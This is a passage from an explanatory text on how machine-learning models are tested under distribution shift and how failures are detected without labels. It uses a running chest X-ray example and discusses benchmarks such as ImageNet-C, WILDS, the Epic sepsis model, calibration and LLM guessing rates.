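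Suppose the developer finds a marker feature that does reappear, switches it off and sees the diagnosis change from pneumonia to healthy. The model may have relied on the marker, but switching off the feature may also have weakened the model's representation of the disease, just as steering towards science altered sentiment. Applying probes for the main signs of disease before and after switching off the feature would help distinguish these explanations. Editing the marker out of the X-ray itself would also help, because it leaves the lungs in the image unchanged.

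## How does accuracy change when the data change?

A second hospital can test how well the X-ray model works there by running it on the hospital's own X-rays and comparing the results with its doctors' diagnoses. This requires no knowledge of the model's activations. Developers want to know how well the model will work before any hospital has to do this, so they build test sets that differ from the training data and measure how far accuracy falls. The size of the drop depends partly on the kind of difference.

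### Three kinds of shift

Let *p(x)* be how often each input occurs, *p(y)* how often each label occurs, and *p(y|x)* the probability of a label given an input. In a covariate shift, *p(x)* changes but *p(y|x)* does not. The second hospital might treat older patients, whose X-rays show more pacemakers and old scars, while any given image implies the same chance of pneumonia as before. A model that had learned *p(y|x)* perfectly would still give the correct probabilities after the shift. Real models learn it well only for the kinds of input that were common in their training data, so their accuracy can fall.

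In a label shift, *p(y)* changes, while ill patients' X-rays and healthy patients' X-rays each look the same as before. The classifier that uses the true sign of disease correctly classifies 80% of ill patients and 80% of healthy ones, so its overall accuracy stays at 80% even if the proportion of ill patients changes. However, the share of its positive reports that are correct does change. At the training hospital, where half the patients are ill, that share is 80%. At a clinic where 10% are ill, the classifier correctly reports 80 of every 1,000 patients as ill and wrongly reports 180 as ill, so only 31% of its positive reports are correct.

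In a concept shift, *p(y|x)* changes, so the correct answer for the same input can change. For example, 95% of patients whose X-rays carry the ward's marker are ill at the training hospital, but only 50% are at the second hospital. A new definition can also cause a concept shift. If doctors adopt stricter criteria for a disease, some records will change from positive to negative, and a model trained on the old criteria will misclassify them.

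Most real changes mix all of these, but each type needs a different remedy. Adjusting the model's thresholds may be enough after a label shift, and would also have recovered many of the findings that the chest X-ray model missed at Stanford. After a concept shift, the developer usually has to collect new labels and retrain the model.

### Ways to build a test

The cheapest method is to damage the images in an existing test set. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) did this in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, which introduced ImageNet-C. It applies 15 types of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity. For each type *c*, one adds up the model's error rates *E* over the severities *s* and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012:

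$$\text{CE}_c(f)=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}(f)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}(\text{AlexNet})}$$

The final score is the average of these ratios over the 15 types. Dividing by the reference network's error stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the score, but it can also reverse a comparison. Suppose the reference network gets 80% of noisy images and 20% of foggy ones wrong, while a new model gets 60% and 30% wrong. The new model's average error is lower, at 45% instead of 50%. But its ratios are 0.75 and 1.5, which average 1.125, so it scores worse than the reference. Adversarial training came to have mixed results on corrupted images in this way.

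Another method is to collect a new test set by the original procedure. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this for ImageNet as closely as they could and published the result in 2019 as ImageNetV2. The new photographs are unaltered, and people classify the old and new sets about equally well, but image models are clearly less accurate on the new one. Small differences in how the collectors chose the photographs apparently caused the drop.

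Researchers can also test a model on data from places or periods left out of its training data. WILDS, a set of benchmarks from 2021, tests tumour classifiers on tissue slides from a new hospital, wildlife classifiers on photographs from new camera sites, and satellite-image classifiers on images from later years. These tests come closest to answering the second hospital's question. However, a new hospital differs from the old ones in its patients, equipment and staff habits all at once, so it is hard to tell which difference caused a drop in accuracy.

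Splitting existing data in a new way gives more control over what changes between training and testing. In *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) used about 45,000 driving scenes recorded by the self-driving company Waymo. The model has to predict where road users will go next. For each split, they chose about 15% of the scenes by a single property, set them aside for testing, and trained on the rest. Because the sensors and data format stay the same, a change in the error has fewer possible explanations.

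| Scenes held out for testing | Change in average error of the predicted final position | Change in predicted collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.6% | −0.2% |
| Most irrelevant road users | +21% | −22% |
| Highest safety risk | +11% | +26% |
| Unusual road layouts | +13% | −5% |

In the second row, the researchers also deleted the irrelevant road users from the test scenes, which ideally would not have affected the predictions for the car itself. Of the three deliberate splits, the risky scenes had the smallest rise in position error but the only rise in collisions, so the ranking of the shifts depends on which measure a developer uses.

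Some researchers build test sets from images that a model got wrong, such as ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance on ImageNet-A. Among more accurate networks, each extra percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A. A low score may therefore reflect mistakes that a network shares with ResNet-50 rather than unusually hard photographs.

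### Robustness beyond accuracy

By 2020, researchers had many defences that worked against artificial changes to data, but they knew little about whether these helped with real changes. To find out, Taori, Dave and colleagues compared 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. A defence can raise accuracy on a shifted test by making the model more accurate overall, so they needed a measure that removed this effect.

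They first looked at 78 models trained in the ordinary way. On ImageNetV2, the accuracy of these models on the old test set predicted their accuracy on the new one almost perfectly. If β(*a*) is the predicted accuracy after the shift for a model with accuracy *a* before it, then effective robustness is

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{after}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{before}}(f)\big)$$

An ordinary model scores about zero. To work out an example, suppose that ordinary models follow the line

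$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{after}})=0.9\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{before}})-0.3$$

where Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The line is made up, but the accuracies in the table are an illustration by Taori and colleagues.

| Model | Before the shift | After the shift | Predicted by the line | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
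| A | 80% | 75% | 67.6% | +7.4 points |
| B | 90% | 76% | 80.3% | −4.3 points |

B is still the better choice for someone who needs a model for the shifted data, because it is right slightly more often. Effective robustness is more useful to a developer, because whatever A's makers did differently might also improve B.

Most defences gave models almost no effective robustness on newly collected photographs. Among models without standard training, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to artificial corruptions, and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks. Robustness to a few individual corruptions, such as changes in brightness, was a better predictor, but training on those corruptions also produced little effective robustness. Training on much more data helped more often than any other approach, but the gains were small.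 EfficientNet-L2, one of the best models, was trained on 300 million extra images. It lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 where the line predicted a loss of 8.6, so its effective robustness was 1.1 points. Another model trained on the same images had an effective robustness of −0.2 points.

Adversarially trained models did better on two kinds of natural change. The first was between neighbouring frames of a video, which look nearly identical to people. On one dataset of such frames, the models' effective robustness averaged 6.7 points, but they were still on average 8.5 points less accurate after the shift than the ordinary models they came from, because their accuracy before it was much lower. The second was from ImageNet photographs to paintings, sculptures and other renditions of the same kinds of object, where one adversarially trained model had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and beat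 its ordinary counterpart by 5.7 points. A sculpture of a dog has the outline of a dog but not its fur, which would favour models that depend on broad patterns. The finding that artificial robustness rarely carries over to natural changes is therefore a fair summary of the tests available in 2020, but there is no reason to expect it to hold for every test.

### Accuracy on the line

The regular pattern on ImageNetV2 also appears in many other tests. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy before and after a shift, applying Φ⁻¹ to both axes. The points often fell very close to a straight line. The line explained 99.7% of the variance for a new version of CIFAR-10 and 98.4% for satellite images from later years. Older methods such as nearest-neighbour classification followed the same line as deep networks.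 Increasing a model's size, training time or amount of data from the same source only moved it along the line.

If this held everywhere, a developer could improve accuracy on ordinary test data and expect accuracy elsewhere to follow. Many researchers took the pattern as evidence that spurious correlations seldom do harm in practice. But Miller and colleagues had already found an exception in the tissue slides from WILDS. Models that were 95% accurate at familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at a new one, so their accuracy at the familiar hospitals was almost useless for predicting their accuracy at the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation.

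The hospital marker shows how the line can slope downwards. Suppose several models each follow the marker for a share *w* of patients and the true sign for the rest. Their accuracy is 80 + 15*w* per cent at the training hospital and 80 − 30*w* per cent at the second, so models lose two points at the second hospital for every point they gain at the first. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy training data combined with irrelevant input variables can also make the line slope downwards, and they proved under what conditions this leads to large errors for linear classifiers.

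Benchmarks often show a rising line, in which models that are more accurate on the original data are also more accurate on the changed data. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that this happens because most benchmarks contain no change that would lower the accuracy of models relying on a spurious correlation. They derived the conditions under which a shift does reveal such models, and showed that the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmarks they checked still had the line. They call these benchmarks misspecified, which is fair if the benchmarks are meant to test reliance on spurious correlations. But a hospital that only wants to know how models perform at similar hospitals can still use the results. For better tests, they suggest data from before and after an event,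 such as a pandemic, that changed the correlations.

An average over all test examples can also hide harmful shifts. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained hundreds or thousands of models for each benchmark and recorded which test examples each model got right. A program called OODSelect then searched for a subset of a chosen size on which models with higher accuracy before the shift did worse. In the chest X-ray benchmark, 1,800 models were trained on four collections of images and tested on a fifth. Their accuracy before the shift had a correlation of 0.86 with their accuracy on all 71,433 test images, but −0.60 with their accuracy on a subset of 55,000 (77%).

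Models can get worse on most of the images even as their average accuracy improves. For example, if a better model loses 2 points on 77% of the images and gains 20 points on the remaining 23%, its overall accuracy rises by about 3 points, and anyone who looks only at the average will miss the loss.

A search for a negative correlation might find one by chance, so the researchers also measured the correlation on models not used in the search. It was weaker but still negative, even when the two groups of models had different architectures. The correlation stayed strongly positive on random subsets and was close to zero on the images that most models got wrong, so difficulty alone does not explain the negative correlation. In the other benchmarks, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation ranged from about half of a collection of online comments to 6% of a set of sketches.

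Some doubt remains even with separate models, because the same images were used for both the search and the measurement. A hospital would also need to know which of its future patients resemble the 55,000, and the study offers only weak clues. For example, one label for conditions of the pleura, the lining of the lungs, applied to 61% of all the test images and 68% of the selected ones. When researchers know the relevant groups in advance, they can simply report accuracy on the group where it is lowest.

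### A sepsis alarm in use

Such gaps have appeared in models that hospitals were already using. Epic, an American medical-records software company, supplied hundreds of hospitals with a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 7% of which involved sepsis, and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

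Part of the apparent fall in AUROC at Michigan may have come from the timing of the scores and not from any change in the patients. Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the onset of sepsis, since a warning is of little use afterwards, and this made the prediction task harder. When they included scores from up to three hours after onset, the AUROC rose to 0.80, within the range Epic had reported. Different patients or a different definition of sepsis could also have lowered the AUROC, but a different rate of sepsis could not by itself, because the AUROC does not depend on how common sepsis is.

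Finding the cause of a drop in accuracy usually takes a further comparison, because unfamiliar data and harder data can both produce one. In the driving benchmark, most of the unusual road layouts were long, straight corridors. A very simple model that saw only the car's own past movement predicted its final position about 5% more accurately on these roads than on familiar ones, while the error of the four larger models rose by between 8% and 37%. This suggests that the unusual roads were probably easier and that the larger models did worse because the roads were unfamiliar. On some image benchmarks, harder examples do seem to contribute to the drop. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) traced much of the fall in accuracy to a larger share of images that models easily confuse with other classes.

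### Language models and leaked questions

The developer of an X-ray model can list the hospitals in its training data, and so can tell which hospitals are new to it. A large language model learns from much of the web, and few developers publish the full text, so an outsider often can't tell whether a question is new to the model. Language models are also trained in stages, so a type of request may be common in the web text used first but missing from the examples of good answers used later.

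Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, avoided some of these difficulties by studying only the last stage of training. They used a public collection of about a million requests that people had sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. They fine-tuned three open models, with 7 to 14 billion weights, on each of 27 subsets of the collection, producing 81 models. They built 192 pairs of training and test data that differed in time, type of user or location. For each pair, GPT-4o judged whether a model trained on the mismatched data or one trained on data like the test requests gave better answers.

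| Difference between training and test requests | Similarity of the requests (0.96 for random splits) | Comparisons lost | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Type of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Location | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The paper summarises these results as a 73% average loss in performance, meaning that the mismatched models lost 73% of the comparisons, not that their answers were 73% worse. If the judge always prefers the slightly better answer, even small differences in quality can produce a very high loss rate. Greater differences between requests also did not always lead to more losses. Requests from different types of user were more alike than requests from different times, yet models mismatched by user type lost about twice as often as those mismatched by time.

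The design of the comparisons may explain part of this. In the comparison across time, the better-matched model had also trained on all the earlier months, so its training data resembled the other model's, whereas in the comparison across types of user, the two models trained on data from separate groups of people. Seegmiller and Preum also noticed that heavy users reused the same templates with small variations. They made sure that no identical example appeared in both the training and test data, but a model trained on the matching group could still have seen requests very close to the test ones. The locations differed partly in language, since one of the sample requests from Paris was in French although the researchers had meant to use only English. The results are good evidence that matching data helps when fine-tuning small models, but the size of the benefit remains unclear.

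*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that more training text helped, whatever its source, provided that the model was large enough and trained for long enough. It proposes that language models cope very well with covariate shift and suffer mainly from data in which the relation between a text and its correct continuation has changed. This seems to conflict with Seegmiller and Preum's result, but the two can both be true because the studies measured different things. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* measured how well models predict text after a long first stage of training, while Seegmiller and Preum measured which of two briefly fine-tuned models a judge preferred.

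Leaked test questions can make a model look as if it copes with anything. Public benchmarks are on the web, often with their answers, and can end up in the training data. If a model has memorised a share *c* of the questions and would get a share *a* of the others right, its score is

$$c+(1-c)\,a$$

A model with a true accuracy of 60% will score 70% if it has memorised the answers to a quarter of the test questions. If the original test and the shifted version have both leaked into the training data, the model may do well on both, and its small drop in accuracy will look like robustness. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues faced this problem when they tried models that learn from images and text together on the subsets found by OODSelect. For these models the correlations were positive again, between 0.62 and 1.00. The researchers did not call the models robust, because the public datasets might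 have been in the models' training data. Alternatively, both the original and the shifted images might have been new to the models, in which case the comparison did not test the intended shift.

Researchers usually write new test questions of the same kind and see whether the score falls. ImageNetV2 is a set of new photographs for testing image models, made after developers had spent years choosing designs by their scores on one public test set. Models with higher scores on the old set also had higher scores on the new one, which suggests that the later gains did not come merely from fitting models to the old set. For language models, researchers can use questions written after the training data ends. A lower score on these is still ambiguous, because newer questions may be harder or may concern events missing from the training data.

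### Robots in changed surroundings

In a simulator, researchers can decide exactly what changes. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests 17 robot policies, models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, on simulated tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket. It makes 22 kinds of change before the task starts, such as moving the camera, and 20 kinds during the task, such as moving an object. Without changes, the policies succeeded between 63.8% and 98.5% of the time. Success fell by 25 to 42 percentage points with changes made before the start and by an average of 26.5 points with changes made during the task. The ranking of the policies also changed. FastWAM succeeded more often than another policy, π0.5, when nothing changed (97.8% versus 93.3%), but less often when things changed during the task (70.1% versus 73.8%).

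Some failures suggested that policies were repeating familiar movements. They made the usual grasp after researchers had removed the object, and moved in nearly the same way when the instruction was meaningless text. When the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, 15 of the 17 policies still succeeded more than 80% of the time. This was one of the best results, but it is less impressive because a policy that ignored its instructions would also have passed that test.

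Training on a particular type of change can help a great deal. After extra training on five types of change, π0.5 was tested on tasks that were not part of that training. Its success rate rose from 19.8% to 96.3% with an obstacle in the way, but only from 8.1% to 20.8% with a changed camera. Such gains apply to changes that developers anticipate and include in training.

Success under single changes was also a poor guide to success under two at once. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 69.6% of the time with one change and 94.2% with another. If the two caused failures independently, it would have succeeded about 66% of the time with both, but its success rate was 12.5%. All five policies tested on this pair scored between 9.2% and 12.9%. That is close to one in eight, and the benchmark has eight test tasks, so the combination may have made seven of them impossible for any robot. Watching the simulations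 would show whether it did. The benchmark's 42 changes can be combined into 861 pairs and 11,480 sets of three.

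## Can failures on new data be noticed without labels?

The tests on changed data all compare a model's answers with correct labels. A hospital that installs the X-ray model may wait months for those labels, and for many patients they never arrive because nobody does a follow-up test. Until then, the hospital has only the X-rays and the model's outputs. It might use them to flag a diagnosis that is probably wrong, to detect that the X-rays have changed, or to estimate the model's accuracy on a whole batch. These tasks need different methods, and a model's outputs can be good enough for one task but useless for another.

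### Calibration

A classifier usually gives each class a probability, and its confidence is the highest of these. The classifier is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the diagnoses it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured departures from this with the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts *n* predictions into bins by confidence, then averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin by its size *nₘ*:

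$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}_m-\text{conf}_m\big|$$

Suppose the X-ray model makes 100 diagnoses, which fall into two bins.

| Diagnoses | Average confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 95% | 51 (85%) |
| 40 | 60% | 26 (65%) |

The ECE is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 percentage points. Over all 100 diagnoses, average confidence is 81% and accuracy is 77%. They differ by only 4 points because the model's underconfidence in one bin partly offsets its overconfidence in the other.

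Large networks are often badly calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, Guo and colleagues measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.9% for an old five-layer network and 16.5% for a more accurate one with 110 layers. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident, and large networks have more capacity to do so.

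Temperature scaling is a simple remedy. It divides the network's raw class scores *z* by one number *T* before turning them into probabilities:

$$\text{confidence}=\max_k\ \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If two classes' scores differ by 3, the confidence is 95% with *T* = 1 and 82% with *T* = 2. Changing *T* doesn't change the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same. The developer chooses the *T* that best fits labelled examples held back from training. This cut the larger network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

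But *T* reflects how scores related to accuracy in the old data. The marker classifier's ECE is 0 at the training hospital but 45 points at the second, where its confidence stays at 95% and its accuracy is 50%. The developer could not have found a better *T* using the training hospital's data.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, measured how well temperature scaling holds up on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The median ECE was 12.7% without scaling and 4.9% with it, so the old *T* still helped, but for the worst quarter of the corruptions the ECE was at least 18% even with scaling. Averaging the probabilities of ten separately trained networks did better, with a median of 3.7% and at least 11% for the worst quarter. On ad-click data in which the researchers replaced some categories with random ones, temperature scaling raised the median ECE from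 9.7% to 11.3%, and averaging networks didn't help either.

### Flagging one wrong answer

A hospital can flag a diagnosis for review by a radiologist when the model's confidence margin, the highest class probability minus the second highest, is below some threshold. Probabilities of 0.50, 0.48 and 0.02 give a margin of 0.02, while 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 give a margin of 0.25, although the confidence (the highest probability) is 0.50 in both cases. With only two classes, the margin ranks cases exactly as confidence does.

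This method assumes that wrong answers tend to have smaller margins than right ones. Only the ranking of the margins matters, so the classifier doesn't need to be calibrated. Calibration isn't enough either, because the marker classifier has the same margin for every patient, which makes it impossible to tell right answers from wrong ones by margin. On real chest X-rays, confidence was a weak signal of errors, though better than heatmaps.

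The assumption often fails for inputs that belong to none of the model's classes. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise ten kinds of bacteria from DNA sequences, then mixed in sequences from 60 other kinds, for which every possible answer was wrong. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers with at least 90% confidence were correct.

### Detecting that the inputs have changed

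A two-sample test asks whether two sets of data could plausibly have come from the same source. Such tests work poorly on raw images, which have thousands of variables, so Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways of shortening the images first. The best was to run the existing classifier on the old and new images and compare the probabilities it gave. For each class, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions of that class's probability:

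$$Z=\sup_z\,|F_{\text{old}}(z)-F_{\text{new}}(z)|$$

With ten classes there are ten chances of a false alarm, so the program reports a change only if at least one test has a p-value below 0.05/10 = 0.005.

In tests on many artificial changes to two sets of small images, this method detected 19% of the changes when given 10 new images, 47% when given 100 and 79% when given 10,000. It needed about 20 images to detect large changes more than half the time, and 10,000 to do the same for small changes.

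The method assumes that a shift in the inputs changes the distribution of the model's outputs, which isn't always true. If both hospitals put the marker on half of their X-rays, the marker classifier reports disease for half the patients at each hospital, and the test finds no change. A test on the marker and the true sign together would find one, because they agree in 77% of X-rays at the training hospital and 50% at the second.

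A real change in the data may also be harmless. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects taken from one range of angles and applied it to photographs from the opposite range. The test correctly detected a difference, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. They even found a difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, because the sixes leaned differently. To judge whether a change matters, they suggest training a second classifier to tell old images from new ones. People then label a few of the images it most confidently identifies as new and check the original model on those. This still requires some labels, though far fewer than an ordinary test.

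### Estimating accuracy on an unlabelled set

Models often lose calibration on new data, so their average confidence doesn't reliably match their accuracy. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes thresholded confidence instead. Suppose the X-ray model is 80% accurate on labelled images from the training hospital. The threshold is the confidence that 80% of those images exceed, say 0.70. If only 65% of the second hospital's images exceed 0.70, the estimated accuracy there is 65%. The method assumes only that the share of images above the threshold still equals the accuracy after the shift, so the images below it need not be the ones the model gets wrong.

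Another method trains two models on the same data with different random seeds and estimates the error rate as the share of new images on which they disagree. This assumes that the models seldom make the same mistake. Two models that both follow the marker would always agree, so the estimated accuracy at the second hospital would be 100%, twice the true figure.

On newly collected ImageNet photographs and artistic versions of the same objects, Garg and colleagues' thresholded-confidence estimates missed the true accuracy by 0.8 points on average, while estimates based on average confidence and on disagreement each missed by about 6. All methods did worse when the test images showed subtypes absent from training. In those tests, thresholded confidence missed by 7 to 18 points, depending on the dataset.

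*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a broader comparison of ten estimation methods, using 29 shifted datasets and 1,444 models. It measures how closely each method's ranking of the models matches their ranking by true accuracy, with 1 for a perfect match, 0 for no relation and −1 for a reversed order.

| Test data | Thresholded confidence | Agreement between models |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with artificial corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 |
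| ImageNetV2 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 |
| Chest X-rays of women who were ill | 0.05 | −0.53 |

A hospital that used agreement to choose a model for the tissue slides would have tended to choose a bad one. The method relies on a linear relation between accuracy before and after a shift, and that relation is missing for these slides. For the X-rays, Yu and colleagues suspect that models are confidently wrong about groups that break a spurious correlation. When they tested categories of pictures without such a correlation, the methods worked again. One of the other eight methods reached 0.78 on the X-rays, but a hospital without labels could not have known which method to choose.

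### Why no method can work for every shift

Garg and colleagues proved that an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new data can be determined from labelled old data and unlabelled new data only under assumptions that also determine how likely each label is for each new input. Without such assumptions, the same inputs can fit two sets of labels, and the classifier's accuracy depends on which set is correct.

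Suppose half the patients at the training hospital are ill. A shadow appears on the X-rays of 90% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones, and the model reports disease whenever it finds a shadow. It is right about 90% of the ill and 70% of the healthy, so its accuracy is 80%. A shadow appears on 60% of all X-rays at the training hospital, but on only 36% at the second hospital.

One explanation is a covariate shift, in which patients with and without a shadow are each as likely to be ill as before. At the training hospital, 75% of patients with a shadow were ill and 87.5% of those without one were healthy, so the model's accuracy would now be 0.36 × 75 + 0.64 × 87.5 = 83%. A label shift would also explain the images. If only 10% of patients are now ill, and ill and healthy patients' X-rays look as they did before, then 0.10 × 90 + 0.90 × 30 = 36% of X-rays have a shadow. In that case, the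 model's accuracy is 0.10 × 90 + 0.90 × 70 = 72%.

The model has therefore either improved by three points or lost eight, and more unlabelled X-rays would not show which. The first calculation reweights the old labelled cases to match the new mix of images. It assumes that the relation between inputs and labels has not changed, which *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes as an assumption common to most methods of this kind. If doctors have also changed their definition of the disease, the accuracy could be almost anything.

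A method that copes with one kind of change may rely on a different assumption. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) found in tests on radar detectors that average confidence became a less reliable estimate of performance as the mix of predicted labels moved away from the training mix. A method that compares the predictions with the training mix was more reliable, with most errors below 10 points. But it would presumably report a real change in the mix of targets as a failure of the detector.

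### Harmful and harmless shifts in tables of data

A hospital mostly wants an alarm when a change makes the model perform worse. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines a harmful shift as one that raises the model's average loss too far above its level under normal conditions. Ordinary tests for shift don't measure this loss, so they raise false alarms when a shift is harmless. To avoid this, *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) monitors disagreement between models.

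Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, adapted this idea to TabPFN and TabICL, two models for tables such as patient records. These models read labelled rows and new rows together and predict the missing labels without retraining. Their monitor, CALD, briefly retrains the last part of the model to stay correct on some labelled old rows, called the anchor, while changing its answers on a batch of new rows. These goals conflict when the new rows resemble the old ones, so the loss on the anchor stays high. If the new rows are very different, the model can change its answers on them and remain accurate on the anchor, so the anchor loss falls. To learn the normal range of this loss, CALD first runs the same procedure on 50 batches of old data. It then raises an alarm if the loss for a new batch is among the lowest 5%.

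The researchers tested CALD on 14 shifts. They counted seven as harmful because accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points. These are averages of their results over the seven shifts of each kind:

| Method | Alarms on harmful shifts | Silence on harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| Model's confidence | 95% | 45% |
| Two-sample test on class probabilities | 88% | 47% |
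| Two-sample test with maximum mean discrepancy | 94% | 17% |

The last test detects harmful shifts well mainly because it nearly always raises an alarm. CALD with TabICL has the best balance of the methods in the table, but it beats plain confidence by only about 12 points on harmless shifts and does no better on harmful ones. The comparison may also overstate CALD's performance, because the researchers chose one of its settings for each dataset using known shifted data. They report that a fixed setting gave similar average detection.

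Some of CALD's false alarms are more serious than others. It almost always raised an alarm for a set of bank customers on which accuracy had fallen by 4.4 points, just under the limit, and many banks would want to know that. But it also did so for a set of diabetes patients on which accuracy had risen by 2.3 points. Nguyen and colleagues argue that no monitor based only on the inputs' features can avoid such mistakes entirely. Accuracy changes when more or fewer new rows fall among the inputs that the model gets wrong, and the monitor can't identify those inputs without labels.

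### Language models that guess

A language model can state its confidence in words or, if asked, as a percentage. This statement is part of the text it generates, so it must be checked like a classifier's confidence, by comparing it with how often answers given with that confidence are right. The plainest way for a model to state low confidence is to decline to answer, and a public test measures how often leading models do so.

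Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs the test, AA-Omniscience. It has 6,000 factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software engineering. What the company calls the hallucination rate is a guessing rate:

$$\text{guessing rate}=\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers}+\text{questions declined}}$$

In November 2025, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, 53%. Of the questions it didn't answer correctly, it answered 88% wrongly instead of declining. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 41% of all the questions and declined about 6%.

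A year later, guessing rates differed widely among the leading models. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

These rates apply only to this test. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model, gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which the company changed to 2% later that day.

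A low guessing rate also doesn't mean that a model answers many questions correctly. In an earlier version of Artificial Analysis's rankings, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%. Artificial Analysis therefore also publishes an index that adds as much for a correct answer as it subtracts for a wrong one, and ignores questions the model declined to answer. Under this scoring, guessing raises the expected score only when the model has more than a 50% chance of being right.

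In autumn 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Its index of 46 implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest index, 54, which together with its guessing rate implies that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and about 5% wrongly. When they gave an answer, Fable 5.1 was right about three times in four and Carbon more than nine times in ten. Someone who can't check the answers would be better off with Carbon, even though it answers fewer questions correctly.

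## How are the groups and rare cases on which a model fails found?

Once a hospital has follow-up results for its patients, it can measure the X-ray model's accuracy directly, but the average may hide a serious failure. Suppose the model is right for 99% of ordinary patients, who make up 98% of the total, but only 40% of a rare group that makes up the other 2%. Its overall accuracy is 0.98 × 99% + 0.02 × 40% = 97.8%, and fixing the problem completely would raise it by only 1.2 points.

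Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in whichever group has the lowest:

$$A_{\text{worst}}=\min_g\ \Pr\big[f(x)=y\mid x\text{ in group }g\big]$$

Here it is 40%. The training method GroupDRO directly optimises performance on the group on which the model performs worst, but *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that such methods assume the developer already knows the groups.

A model may fail on a great many groups and rare cases. In a long-tailed class distribution, a few classes are common and most are rare. For example, if the *k*-th most common of 1,000 diagnoses has a frequency proportional to 1/*k*, the most common accounts for 13% of cases. Each of the 900 rarest accounts for less than 0.14%, but together they account for 31%.

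Small groups are also hard to measure. If the model is right for 20 of 50 patients in a group, the usual 95% interval is

$$\hat p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}=0.40\pm0.136$$

so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 54%. Halving that range takes four times as many patients, and finding even 50 from a group that makes up 2% of the total means labelling about 2,500. At the extreme, *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a test of AI agents that use scientific simulators, has a scenario with only one question. The gap between the best and worst models on it is 100 points, which means almost nothing.

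### Groups that someone has recorded

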